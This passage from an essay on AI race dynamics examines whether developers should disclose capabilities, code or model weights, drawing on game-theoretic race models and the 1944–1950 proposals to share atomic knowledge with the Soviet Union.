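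Code and scientific ideas are riskier to share because a rival can use them to catch up. If every developer has the same algorithms, Bostrom argues, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them can build systems close to the best. He imagines a team that needs six extra months to make a finished AI controllable. It could do the work and still finish first if it had a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, stopping to do it would let a less careful team win. A close race also puts a team at a disadvantage if its precautions make its AI slower or less capable. And the more teams there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

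Bostrom makes an exception for early research. Ideas that developers publish long before anyone can build dangerous AI will have spread by then anyway, so publishing them does little to make the final stage of the race closer. A developer could therefore start out open and become secretive later. But if it can do so whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't commit it to sharing anything at the critical moment. Rivals may also suspect that it is open for other reasons, such as hiring, since many researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

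Openness about capabilities would give governments and the public time to prepare. Bostrom thinks it might also make governments more likely to take over leading AI projects, because they could see when to intervene. The effect of openness on the race depends on what rivals do once they know whether they are ahead or behind.

### Why knowing who is ahead can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, that it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

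A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and both know both numbers. If both were completely safe, the stronger team would win, so the weaker team cuts its precautions to get ahead, and the stronger team cuts its own in response. This continues until the weaker team has no precautions left and a score of 0.9. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to keep its safety level just below 0.1, so the chance of disaster is about 90%.

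If the weaker team's capability were only 0.2, the stronger team could set its safety level at almost 0.8 and still be sure of winning. The chance of disaster would then be about 20%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team can't tell whether its rival is at 0.9 or 0.2, so it behaves the same way in both cases. In the model's equilibrium, where neither team would gain by changing its plan, each sets its safety level at half its own capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Disclosure raises that chance to 90% if the rival is at 0.9 and lowers it to 20% if the rival is at 0.2.

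The next table averages over all possible pairs of teams with an enmity of 1, using the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived for two teams. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown, and a wider range means skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

| Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
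|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The good and bad effects of disclosure cancel out in the first row, and the bad effect is larger in the other two. When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams take risks if they are close in capability.

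Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. But AI developers test their own models constantly, so they could hardly remain this ignorant.

Enmity matters as much as information. If it falls to 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, disclosure becomes the safer policy: the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. This suggests that a leader should try to convince rivals of its good intentions before it tells them how close they are. Adding teams also raises the risk, from 67% with two teams to 83% with five when enmity is 1 and capabilities are public and range from 0 to 1. That supports Bostrom's concern about code, since publishing it can both narrow the gap and add teams.

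### Far apart or neck and neck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with luck affecting who wins. It defines the race's "decisiveness" as how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose capability minus safety is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 88% of the time if it is 20.

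They find that states compete less if disclosure shows they are far apart, but may give up most of their precautions to win if it shows they are close. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

The case for disclosing capabilities is stronger when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. Two states that learn they are evenly matched won't abandon their precautions if doing so barely changes their chances. Disclosure still helps when it shows a weak state that it has little hope, since that state might otherwise take risks to try to win.

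The danger from disclosure in this example is also smaller than it first appears. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the earlier model's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not capabilities are public. So disclosure is harmful when decisiveness is fairly high, but the harm disappears again when the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four historical cases.

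| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | The missile race of the 1950s (high risk) |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race (high risk) | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, but no rival raced to match it. Most countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up, partly because they receive peaceful nuclear technology in return. The United States did not treat its satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January.

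Secrecy about capabilities can speed up a race, as the Cold War missile race shows. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States rapidly built up its own force. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few they had.

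That seems optimistic. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned the truth. The cases are also a weak test of the model, because it is about skipping safety precautions and they are about building more missiles or hurrying a satellite. The four cases illustrate the model but don't show how often it holds.

Applying the result to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when researchers are improving something they already understand. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and it put speed first. AI developers mostly build improved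 versions of existing systems, which suggests high decisiveness, but an unexpected discovery could still overturn a small lead. The model therefore doesn't clearly settle whether they should publish their capabilities today. Like Bostrom's argument about timing, it suggests that publishing them is safer early in a race than near the end.

### Seeing whether a rival keeps its word

In both models, rivals choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. The models therefore leave out the main reason for openness in tit-for-tat and GRIT, which is that a developer must see a rival's restraint to reward it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information has different effects where states can make agreements, because each state can then make its behaviour depend on the other's.

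In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm keeps level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If that firm gets ahead of the research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

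If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however much they see of each other. If the risk is high enough and the firms can see each other, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because each firm would do better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game.

In one of their examples, from the middle range, a firm with a small lead expects to earn 0.345 for every unit of its current profit if it races. If it slows to the safe pace, its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader starts racing again, the leader gets 0.340. By the same formulas, the leader gets 0.370 if the rival slows down once they are level. Slowing first is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate.

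The odds are this favourable because the leader can immediately see what its rival is doing and rejoin the race on equal terms. Real developers often have internal models more advanced than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it.

Suppose two firms are level and pacing, with the other values as before and the same risk at any distance beyond the safe level. Each firm gets 0.400 by continuing to pace. A firm that secretly speeds up would get 0.345 if its rival noticed at once, 0.395 if it noticed after half a period, and 0.410 if it noticed after a full period. A firm does better by secretly speeding up when the delay is longer than about 0.6 of a period. The length of a period is arbitrary, but here it is long enough that a firm at full speed would multiply its profit about seven times if its rival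 stood still.

A firm could shorten the delay by revealing its internal progress, for example by giving an outside assessor (an "embedded evaluator") access similar to an employee's. This would make pacing easier to sustain, but one firm would still have to slow down first.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which a firm that stops development can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the profit from going further, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

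A small increase in transparency could do harm where a large one would help if each firm is only moderately sure that its rival is not a reckless type that never stops. When news that a rival has stopped travels very slowly, a firm may as well stop at once rather than wait for it. Somewhat faster news makes waiting more attractive, so both firms may wait and neither stop. With faster news still, stopping first becomes worthwhile again because the other firm will soon follow.

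Both papers are theoretical and assume that firms understand the risks they face. They differ from the earlier models largely on whether the race ends. In the earlier models, one winner builds the decisive system and the others can do nothing about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, being ahead brings higher profits, but the other firm can always respond. If the next AI system settles the contest, a response comes too late.

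Ideally, a leader would reveal its conduct without revealing its position. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that a rival may copy restraint it can see but take more risks once it knows it is behind. Capability scores reveal both conduct and position, because a sudden jump shows that a developer has sped up and where it now stands. An outside assessor could partly separate the two, for example by confirming, without publishing the scores, that a company had tested a model for the promised month.

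This would work best for promises about procedures. If a developer has promised to keep its systems below a certain level of capability, an assessor can't confirm that it has kept its word without revealing something about how capable they are.

### Giving away the finished model

The most generous form of openness is to publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Supporters hope that this will remove the reason to race, because no developer can use the technology to dominate the others if everyone will have it. Elon Musk defended the founding of OpenAI in similar terms, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. He thought the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had exceptional power.

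The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this reasoning, because a team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less enmity, and less enmity means more safety. But releasing an AI model also narrows the capability gap between teams, which reduces safety. Suppose two teams know that their capabilities differ by 0.4 and have an enmity of 1. The leader's safety level is then about 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader gives away its AI model and the gap shrinks to 0.1, enmity would have to fall to 0.25 to keep the risk the same. If the gap disappears, the teams take no precautions unless enmity disappears too.

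A release also gives away only one model. Rivals may still expect a later system to bring a decisive advantage, and the released weights may help them build it. The developer cannot take the weights back, but it has no obligation to release its next model, and the advantage that rivals fear losing may depend on that one.

Publishing weights also increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the danger increased when both the winner and the loser of the race could affect safety, because each state got less of the benefit of its own precautions. Musk's argument depends on many owners of AI keeping each other in check. Bostrom replies that this may not work if some technologies favour attack over defence. If an engineered microbe were cheap and could do enormous damage, and protection against it were very expensive, enabling more people to make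 one would not produce a balance of power. He also warns that systems built on the same code might all share the same flaw.

Free models could slow the race in another way, by reducing the profits that pay for research. Bostrom cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which innovations that a philanthropist gives away crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. He still thinks a single developer's openness would probably speed up AI development, especially if it publishes theoretical work. The effect is less certain when the developer gives away a finished product that competes directly with commercial ones, as open-weight models often do.

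Developers may also have selfish reasons to publish their models. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. A developer that publishes its model gains from other people's improvements, and perhaps from a better reputation that helps it recruit, but it also lets competitors study and build on the model.

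Suppose the leader is at 100 and its nearest rival is at 90. Opening the leader's model would add 5 to the leader's position and 8 to the rival's, shrinking the lead from 10 to 7, so the leader keeps the model closed. A developer at 60 would also gain 5 by opening its model, but the leader would gain only 1 because it has little to learn from a weaker model. The developer would then be 36 behind the leader instead of 40. Even if opening the model also added 20 to the position of another laggard at 70, the developer's gap to its strongest competitor would still be 36, because the leader would remain ahead of that laggard.

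Mladenovic and colleagues therefore expect open release to appeal mainly to developers that are behind. Their model leaves out the possibility of disaster, so it can help explain why developers choose open release but can't be used to judge whether that choice is safe. They also treat total scientific progress as the social goal, which is an odd choice if the worry is that progress is too fast.

If they are right about the incentives, a laggard's decision to publish its weights gives rivals little evidence of goodwill, since a laggard that wanted to win might do the same. A release by the leader would be stronger evidence, because a leader that planned to dominate the others would be giving up its best means of doing so. But a leader with good intentions would also be giving up the lead that lets it stop and test its next system.

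## Proposals to share atomic knowledge, 1944 to 1950

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials argued over how much of their work to reveal to the Soviet Union. This is the closest any sole leader has come to using openness to prevent a race. The proposals ranged from telling Stalin that the bomb project existed to putting every dangerous nuclear plant in the world under one international body. The Soviet Union received only one detailed offer, in 1946, and rejected it.

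### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned of the joint American and British bomb project when he reached England. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he suggested to both men that the United States tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy.

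Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from his wartime memoranda. He expected that any country with great industrial resources might soon be able to build these weapons, so the United States would lose its lead and the danger would remain. He thought ordinary arms control would not be enough, because rivals could prepare in secret. Governments would have to open their science and industry, including military preparations, and none would do so without trusting the others. Bohr therefore wanted the United States to raise the subject "in a spirit of friendly advice" before the bomb was ready, because a later approach might look like an attempt at coercion.

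In the first talks he proposed, governments would only have to discuss what they would do if the new possibilities in physics were realized, not explain how to build a bomb. Scientists everywhere knew those possibilities in outline. Each government could then judge the others' sincerity by the concessions they were prepared to make.

Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea at Hyde Park in September 1944. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), called for the utmost secrecy, continued joint work on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan, and enquiries into Bohr's activities. They recorded no reasons, but they evidently hoped to keep the bomb within their own partnership. Bohr had left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security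 risk.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, and other spies were already passing information to Moscow. The disclosure Bohr proposed would therefore have done the Allies little harm. Stalin would have learned little from it except that they were willing to tell him, and he could see from their silence that they were unwilling.

An offer in 1944 would still have faced the power shift problem, because the Americans would have had to keep their word after they had the bomb. Bohr argued that they would be even harder to believe if they waited until then to make the offer.

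### Stimson's direct approach

In July 1945 Stimson, the US Secretary of War, doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more freedom. By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that the Soviets would resent any attempt to use the bomb to press them for internal change, and that the United States should approach them without delay.

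Stimson thought that if the United States made an offer, the Soviets might exploit it and get the bomb a little sooner. But if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He thought they would need between four and twenty years, but the exact date mattered less to him than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

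Stimson wanted to consult the British and then go directly to Moscow. The United States would offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the consent of the others. The three countries might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He opposed starting with an international conference because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from many small nations seriously.

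Stimson also wrote that you make a man trustworthy by trusting him. Taken literally, this is poor advice, since people in Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment were quickest to exploit partners who always cooperated. But his proposal was more careful, because each American concession depended on a Soviet one. As Patterson noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, it did not include revealing how to manufacture the weapon. Its main weakness was that Stimson did not explain how either country would check that the other had stopped work.

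President Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that there was no secret to give away, because the secret would give itself away. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war and then slept until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying a big stick, and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson wanted to keep the secret.

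A history by the US Department of Energy describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic. But in the notes, seven people agree with Stimson and only three clearly oppose him, though one of the seven wanted to wait six months before deciding anything. The larger problem was that they mostly debated whether to share information about the bomb, while Stimson's main point was that the United States should approach Moscow directly. Truman had to remind them that nobody was considering giving away industrial knowledge.

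The public would probably have made the same mistake. In polls that month, about 70% of Americans and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Secretary of State James Byrnes also wanted to use the bomb as leverage, and went to a foreign ministers' conference in London with what Stimson called "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". The threat failed, and the conference achieved little. At one point the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. When Truman addressed Congress in October, he proposed talks with Britain and Canada and did not mention the Soviet Union as a partner.

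That autumn, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, and General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, proposed that the United States unilaterally announce, at a suitable point in negotiations, that it would make no more bombs. It would go on producing nuclear material but store it in bars for future power stations. Groves and Bush wrote that the only drawback would be a period of preparation before the country could use the material in bombs. That made the step safe but also weak evidence of good intentions, since a government that meant to keep its monopoly could have taken it just as safely.

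### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, to prepare the American position. The committee enlisted a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

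The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to make sure that no material went missing and that no plant had a hidden military purpose. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run all dangerous plants. That would make inspection much simpler, because any dangerous plant run by a country would be a violation.

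The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. The disadvantage for the United States was that the Soviet Union would be much closer to a bomb than before. The consultants also relied on "denatured" fuel, which they wrongly believed nobody could use in weapons. Oppenheimer and his colleagues acknowledged that sharing any American knowledge could help a rival programme.

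Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in Congress, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but made the terms harsher. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it, although the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally block such action. He also gave private industry a larger role in mining and put a survey of uranium and thorium deposits near the start.

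Baruch had reason to care about speed, because he estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing but might need only 12 months if it seized an Authority plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. But abolishing the veto would not have helped much. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse anyway, and the other countries would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever the voting rules were. Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

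Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

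### Who would have to go first

The two governments disagreed most seriously about the order of the steps. Both plans would have ended with no national atomic weapons, but each would have left a different country exposed if the process stopped halfway.

| Proposal | First steps | When the United States gives up its bombs | Who is most exposed if the process stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Countries open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information and admit inspectors | At the end | Both: the Soviet Union has shown its sites and the United States has shared its know-how |
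| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Countries set up the Authority and disclose their facilities in stages | At the end | Mainly the Soviet Union |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium deposits | Once controls and punishments are working | The Soviet Union |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Countries ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks | Within three months | The United States |

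Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: information about its scientific progress and about its uranium, both of which the Americans lacked. The Baruch Plan would make it reveal both, after which the United States could decide whether to continue with the plan, a power Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could keep making bombs in the meantime.

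The Soviets also had reason to fear inspections, because the United States would learn where Soviet mines and laboratories were, making them easier to bomb. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack while the United States had an atomic monopoly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan.

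Gromyko's proposal to scrap atomic bombs before inspections began was no better for the Americans. They were sending their troops home from Europe while large Soviet forces remained, and they saw the bomb as a deterrent. If they had scrapped it and the Soviets had then kept inspectors out, they would have lost the deterrent without learning anything about Soviet atomic work.

A government could therefore refuse even if it wanted the final agreement. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 2 from a completed system but lose 3 if it revealed its mines and the talks then collapsed. It should begin only if it sees more than a 60% chance that the Americans will finish the process. If the United States would also gain 2 from a completed system but lose 6 if it disarmed and the Soviets did not finish, it should accept Gromyko's sequence only if it sees more than a 75% chance that they will. If each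 side put the other's chance of finishing at 50%, both would refuse, and each could accuse the other of wanting a race.

Osgood's answer would be to divide the exchange into smaller steps, but this was difficult because some steps were much easier to reverse than others. The United States could turn stored material back into bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its mines once American planners knew them. Nor could the United States take back know-how it had shared with the Soviets.

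### What sharing would have cost

The United States had already published a good deal about the bomb. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's expense and set the limit of what people could discuss publicly. He thought the report would help the Soviets little. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

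The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" that interfered with the reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for the bomb. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two and noticed the deletion, which may itself have been useful to them.

Soviet spies supplied more detail, and Stalin decided to copy the American method. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This was at the short end of Stimson's estimate and close to an earlier forecast. In September 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant had predicted that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. As late as 1948, Groves wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to come close to matching the American project. Officials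 who believed this had less reason to trade the monopoly for an agreement.

The scientific exchange that Truman described to his cabinet would probably have added little to what the Soviets learned from Smyth and Fuchs. Engineering help would have been much more valuable. In 1946 the Soviets were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, so practical advice could have saved them time. But Stimson had not offered such help, and Baruch would have withheld it until the control system was working.

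The United States had more to lose than scientific secrets. It had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947, and an adversary that knew this might have feared them less. Negotiators might also have exposed its secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Halting production would have mattered even more, since the arsenal grew to more than 100 bombs by 1949. Secrecy about the basic science protected very little by comparison, though Truman's cabinet could not have known how much Fuchs had passed on.

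### Bohr's open world

Bohr concluded that the negotiations had failed because governments tried to agree on controls before they trusted one another enough to accept them. In May 1948 he suggested to the US Secretary of State that the United States offer immediate mutual openness, with each country granting access to any information the others wanted. Agreement on controls could come afterwards. He thought the countries that had pioneered atomic energy should make the offer because they had valuable information to give.

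Bohr made the case publicly in his letter to the United Nations of 9 June 1950, less than a year after the Soviet test. By then the United States had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. He called for an "open world", in which every country would know about the others' social conditions and technical projects, including military ones. He believed an offer of openness would do good even if a rival refused it, because the refusal "would amount to a confession of lack of confidence" in the rival's own cause.

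Openness would have been much harder for the Soviet Union than for the United States, however. Americans already published much about their country, whereas Stalin's government depended on controlling what its citizens and foreigners knew. Bohr conceded that abolishing barriers would require greater changes in countries that had developed in "temporary seclusion". A Soviet refusal might therefore have shown only that the regime feared its own people, which would reveal little about whether it planned to attack other countries.

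According to Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985), the letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985. Soviet scientists then tried something like Bohr's idea. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov with initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. In that case the side that was behind opened up first, under a leader who was already loosening censorship at home.

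### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

One argument that an earlier offer might have softened the race is that an approach along Bohr's lines would have reached Stalin before he ordered a crash programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Bernstein (1975) counts keeping the atomic project secret from the Soviet Union among Roosevelt's decisions, which suggests that the secrecy was not inevitable. Some later American actions, such as Truman's cancellation of wartime aid, may also have hardened Soviet attitudes.

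David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives reasons for the opposite view in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He describes cables from late 1946 in which Stalin and Molotov worked carefully on their position at the UN. In November, Stalin even approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the inspection bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. A scientific adviser had also recently warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway sees no sign in this that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Criticising Baruch while offering a coherent alternative also helped Stalin deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly.

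Historians whose work Zaidi and Dafoe summarise found that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, saw scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that agreement would have required radically different circumstances.

Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first remark alone describes an exploiter, but read with the second it could equally describe a security-seeker who expected his rival to race.

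Most of this evidence dates from after Hiroshima, when Stalin had seen the bomb used and knew that his allies had hidden it from him, so it is weaker evidence about 1944. Still, he was spying on the project during the war, and he would very probably have built a bomb even after a friendly conversation with his allies about it.

But Stimson had assumed that too. He hoped to affect how the two countries dealt with each other once both had the bomb, and perhaps how many bombs they built. Stalin's determination to have a bomb is strong evidence that openness could not have prevented a Soviet programme, but much weaker evidence that it could not have led to a smaller race or earlier inspections.

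The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is weak evidence about Stalin's motives, because a security-seeker might have rejected it almost as readily as an exploiter. Suppose an observer had seen a 30% chance that Stalin was a security-seeker, and expected 80% of security-seekers and 90% of exploiters to reject a plan that made them reveal their secrets first. The rejection should have lowered that chance only to about 28%. The Americans might have learned more from the offers that Bohr and Stimson had in mind, but nobody made them.

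## Trading technology for restraint

The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union peaceful nuclear technology if it gave up the bomb, but the Soviets would have had to reveal their mines and laboratories before they could be sure of getting anything in return. In a preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when rivals can keep such a trade going without an enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons.

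In this bargain, the leader regularly shares discoveries it made some time ago, and the laggard stays out of the dangerous line of research. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on. The leader keeps working at full speed, so the bargain ends the race without stopping the technology's development.

### How the bargain works

Stafford and Trager imagine two states that build up knowledge in one field of AI, one discovery at a time. The gap is how many discoveries the leader is ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery new to both states has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. In every later period, the winner receives a prize and the loser suffers a loss.

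Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state that has one to itself gets the whole benefit, while two states that share it get half each. Under the bargain, the leader keeps the breakthrough but hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, and accidents become rarer because only the leader does research.

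These are the values in the paper's main example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor (what a payoff of 1 next period is worth now) | 0.95 |
| Cost of a period of research | 1 |
| Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 40% |
| Chance that a discovery beyond the leader's knowledge is the breakthrough | 10% |
| Expected accident cost to each state for each state doing research | 0.25 a period |
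| Benefit of an ordinary discovery | 0.9 a period, or 0.45 each if both have it |
| Winner's prize | 1 a period |
| Loser's loss | 4 a period |

With this discount factor, a payoff of 1 in every later period is worth 19 now. Handing over a discovery therefore lowers the leader's discounted payoff by 19 × 0.45, or 8.55, while losing the race lowers the loser's by 76.

The next table shows what these payoffs imply at different gaps. The laggard chooses between staying out and racing. The leader has just made an ordinary discovery and chooses whether to share an older one. Refusing restarts the race. The figures exclude what each state already earns from earlier discoveries.

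| Gap | Laggard stays out | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | The laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | The leader defects |

The bargain is worth the same at every gap because it holds the gap constant, but the value of racing varies with the gap. A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give it up. A leader three or more steps ahead is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Each side fears the race enough to keep the bargain only when the gap is two steps.

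In this example, a laggard never gives up without getting something in return, however far behind it is, because ordinary discoveries are worth having even to a state that is sure to lose. A period of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, including the expected loss from an accident, and raises it by 3.42 on average. If a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 a period instead of 0.9, a distant laggard would drop out on its own.

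Stafford and Trager then cut the loser's loss from 4 to 1, and the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would now always accept it, but the leader has much less to fear from being overtaken. Even at a gap of 1, the leader gets 45.0 by refusing to share and 43.9 by sharing. Raising the loss has the opposite effect, and by the same formulas a loss of 10 makes the bargain possible at gaps of 3 and 4.

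The leader also has more reason to share its technology when research endangers both states. If each state's research imposed expected accident losses of more than 0.45 a period on both of them, the leader would share however far ahead it was, just to stop the laggard from doing research.

The bargain offers the laggard little, as its −2.4 shows. The laggard accepts certain eventual defeat because racing would probably end in the same defeat and leave it worse off. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might refuse on principle or distrust its own estimate of the odds. The leader could make acceptance easier by promising to treat the loser well. If the laggard believed the promise and expected a loss of only 1, while the leader still feared a loss of 4, the bargain would work at gaps of 1 and 2.

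### An offer, not a gift

The table assumes that both states already expect the bargain to hold. Two states in the middle of a race still have to form that expectation. The leader can start this alone by announcing its terms, but it would be unwise to start by handing over discoveries.

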